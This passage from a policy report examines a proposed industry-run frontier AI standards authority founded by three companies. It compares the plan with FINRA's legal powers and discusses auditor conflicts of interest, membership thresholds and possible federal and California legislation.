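Experts without ties to the industry are hard to find, and both possible scientific advisers have such ties. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI and might need the authority's certificate. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. Either could contribute a great deal of technical knowledge, but Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about auditors, and Christiano would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

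### Who would be covered

Meta and many developers of open-weight models would not be part of the first round of evaluations, according to 李. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the tests that determine which models count as frontier models. Its membership rules were still undecided.

This would spare Meta the cost of the first evaluations while its competitors paid for theirs. But if Meta had no vote, the founders could set the threshold and choose the tests before its models qualified.

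Suppose the authority set the threshold at a score of 80 on a test of hacking skills, and Meta's best model scored 75. Meta would be exempt for now, but after one more successful training run it might have to follow rules written by three competitors. Letting Meta comment and vote on rules that are likely to apply to it within a year would be fairer than making it wait until it reached the threshold.

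The exemption could also leave a safety gap, because a model just under the threshold can do nearly as much damage as one just above it, especially if it is open-weight. The authority could require a short test starting well below the threshold and a full evaluation only above it. That would cost smaller developers less than full membership while still catching a model whose score understated its danger.

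Other groups are drafting standards more openly. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards organisations. Its *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help develop a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. This approach includes outsiders from the first draft, but reaching consensus among so many people can take years, and the models may have changed by then.

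### Progress by December 2026

The authority doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. On 21 October, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reported that the authority's founders still expected to start at the end of the year or early in 2027. They were still arguing about whether it should test models itself, and hadn't settled the test standards or its powers. None of the three companies seems to have announced a launch since then.

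The same article summarises a report by The Information that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three longer-term ways of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people): an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, a merger of the leading laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He preferred the agency and rejected the dominant company, but said that OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind while everyone tried to agree.

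Hassabis may now have more time to pursue his proposal. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, and he plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National.

### How the plan differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research, it writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses their employees, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The plan for the new authority includes several of these jobs but not the legal powers behind them.

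| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported by October 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | An agreement among three companies | The founders can change or abandon it |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided | A developer may be able to stay out or leave |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not set out | Breaking a rule may cost only reputation |
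| Government oversight | The SEC approves most rule changes and hears appeals | None planned | An unhappy developer has no regulator to appeal to |
| Number of firms | About 3,000 | Three founders | Each founder has far more influence than a broker |

A broker that refuses to pay a FINRA fine risks losing its business, because it must be a member to deal with the public. This lets FINRA impose large penalties. In 2021, for example, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million. An AI developer could leave a voluntary authority rather than pay a fine. If membership earned it an extra $20 million a year, leaving for two years would cost it $40 million, which is less than a $57 million fine.

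A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations under the SEC's supervision, and FINRA's predecessor registered under it the following year. Membership was voluntary, but the law let members refuse to sell securities to non-members at the discount that dealers gave each other. This gave most brokers that relied on those discounts a strong reason to join. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

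This is a good example of a voluntary body becoming a building block, but the process took 44 years and needed government involvement from the start. Cloud providers or insurers could offer certified AI developers better terms, as the brokers gave each other discounts. Without a law like the 1938 one, however, companies that jointly refused those terms to outsiders would face a serious risk under competition law.

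SEC oversight also gives outsiders a way to object. When FINRA wants to change a rule, the SEC usually publishes the proposal and invites comments before it decides. If the AI authority had a similar supervisor, Cohere could argue in public that a test was too expensive or favoured Google's models, and a government official would have to answer. Under the current plan, Cohere would have to persuade the founders or go to court.

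The AI authority would certify the auditors who oversee its founders, a conflict of interest that FINRA has to a lesser degree because it mainly licenses people who work for the firms it oversees. If METR published a damaging report on Anthropic, Anthropic could later have a say in whether METR kept its certificate. Decisions about auditors would be more credible if no developer took part in them.

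FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily control it, yet public representatives still outnumber industry representatives on its board. The AI authority would have so few members that two of its three founders could form a majority. It would therefore need independent directors even more than FINRA does.

Copying FINRA would not guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's firm was a FINRA member when his investment fraud collapsed in 2008, and both FINRA and the SEC had failed to uncover it. The comparison shows which powers the AI authority lacks, but it would also need inspectors who could recognise a dangerous model and were willing to embarrass the company that built it.

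### Where the missing powers could come from

Contracts could supply some of these powers without a new law. Each founder could pay a $100 million deposit, agree to lose part of it if an independent panel found a serious breach, and accept that it couldn't get the money back for two years after leaving. The delay would keep a founder from escaping a fine simply by leaving. The contract wouldn't bind developers that never joined. Small firms couldn't afford the same deposit, so the amount would have to depend on revenue.

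Only a government can make membership compulsory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked for binding rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wrote in his November essay that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

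If Congress copied the founders' rules into law without review, the law could hold back smaller developers. *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central opinion piece, argues that the six signatories of the White House accord already had the internal controls they promised, so a law based on the accord would require little new work from them, while smaller developers would have to build everything from scratch. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

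Lawmakers could still use the founders' technical work without giving them control. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but wants a government authority to have the final word. Under that approach, the authority could propose a test, and a federal agency could approve, change or reject it after hearing from other developers. The SEC handles FINRA's rules in a similar way.

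California may act before Congress. It has already passed laws to create a public registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI safety. On 18 November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, not the companies, set the baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on why AI developers struggle to cooperate.

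California's plans overlap with the authority's work on auditors. If the two set different requirements, an auditor may need two approvals to do the same job. If California accepts the authority's certificate, the founders' standard would gain legal force in the state where all three have their main AI operations or headquarters. California could accept the certificate only if the authority takes the later steps of giving outsiders votes, excluding developers from decisions on auditors, and applying penalties to the founders. The three companies would then have to open up their authority to gain legal force for its standard, which they can't provide themselves.
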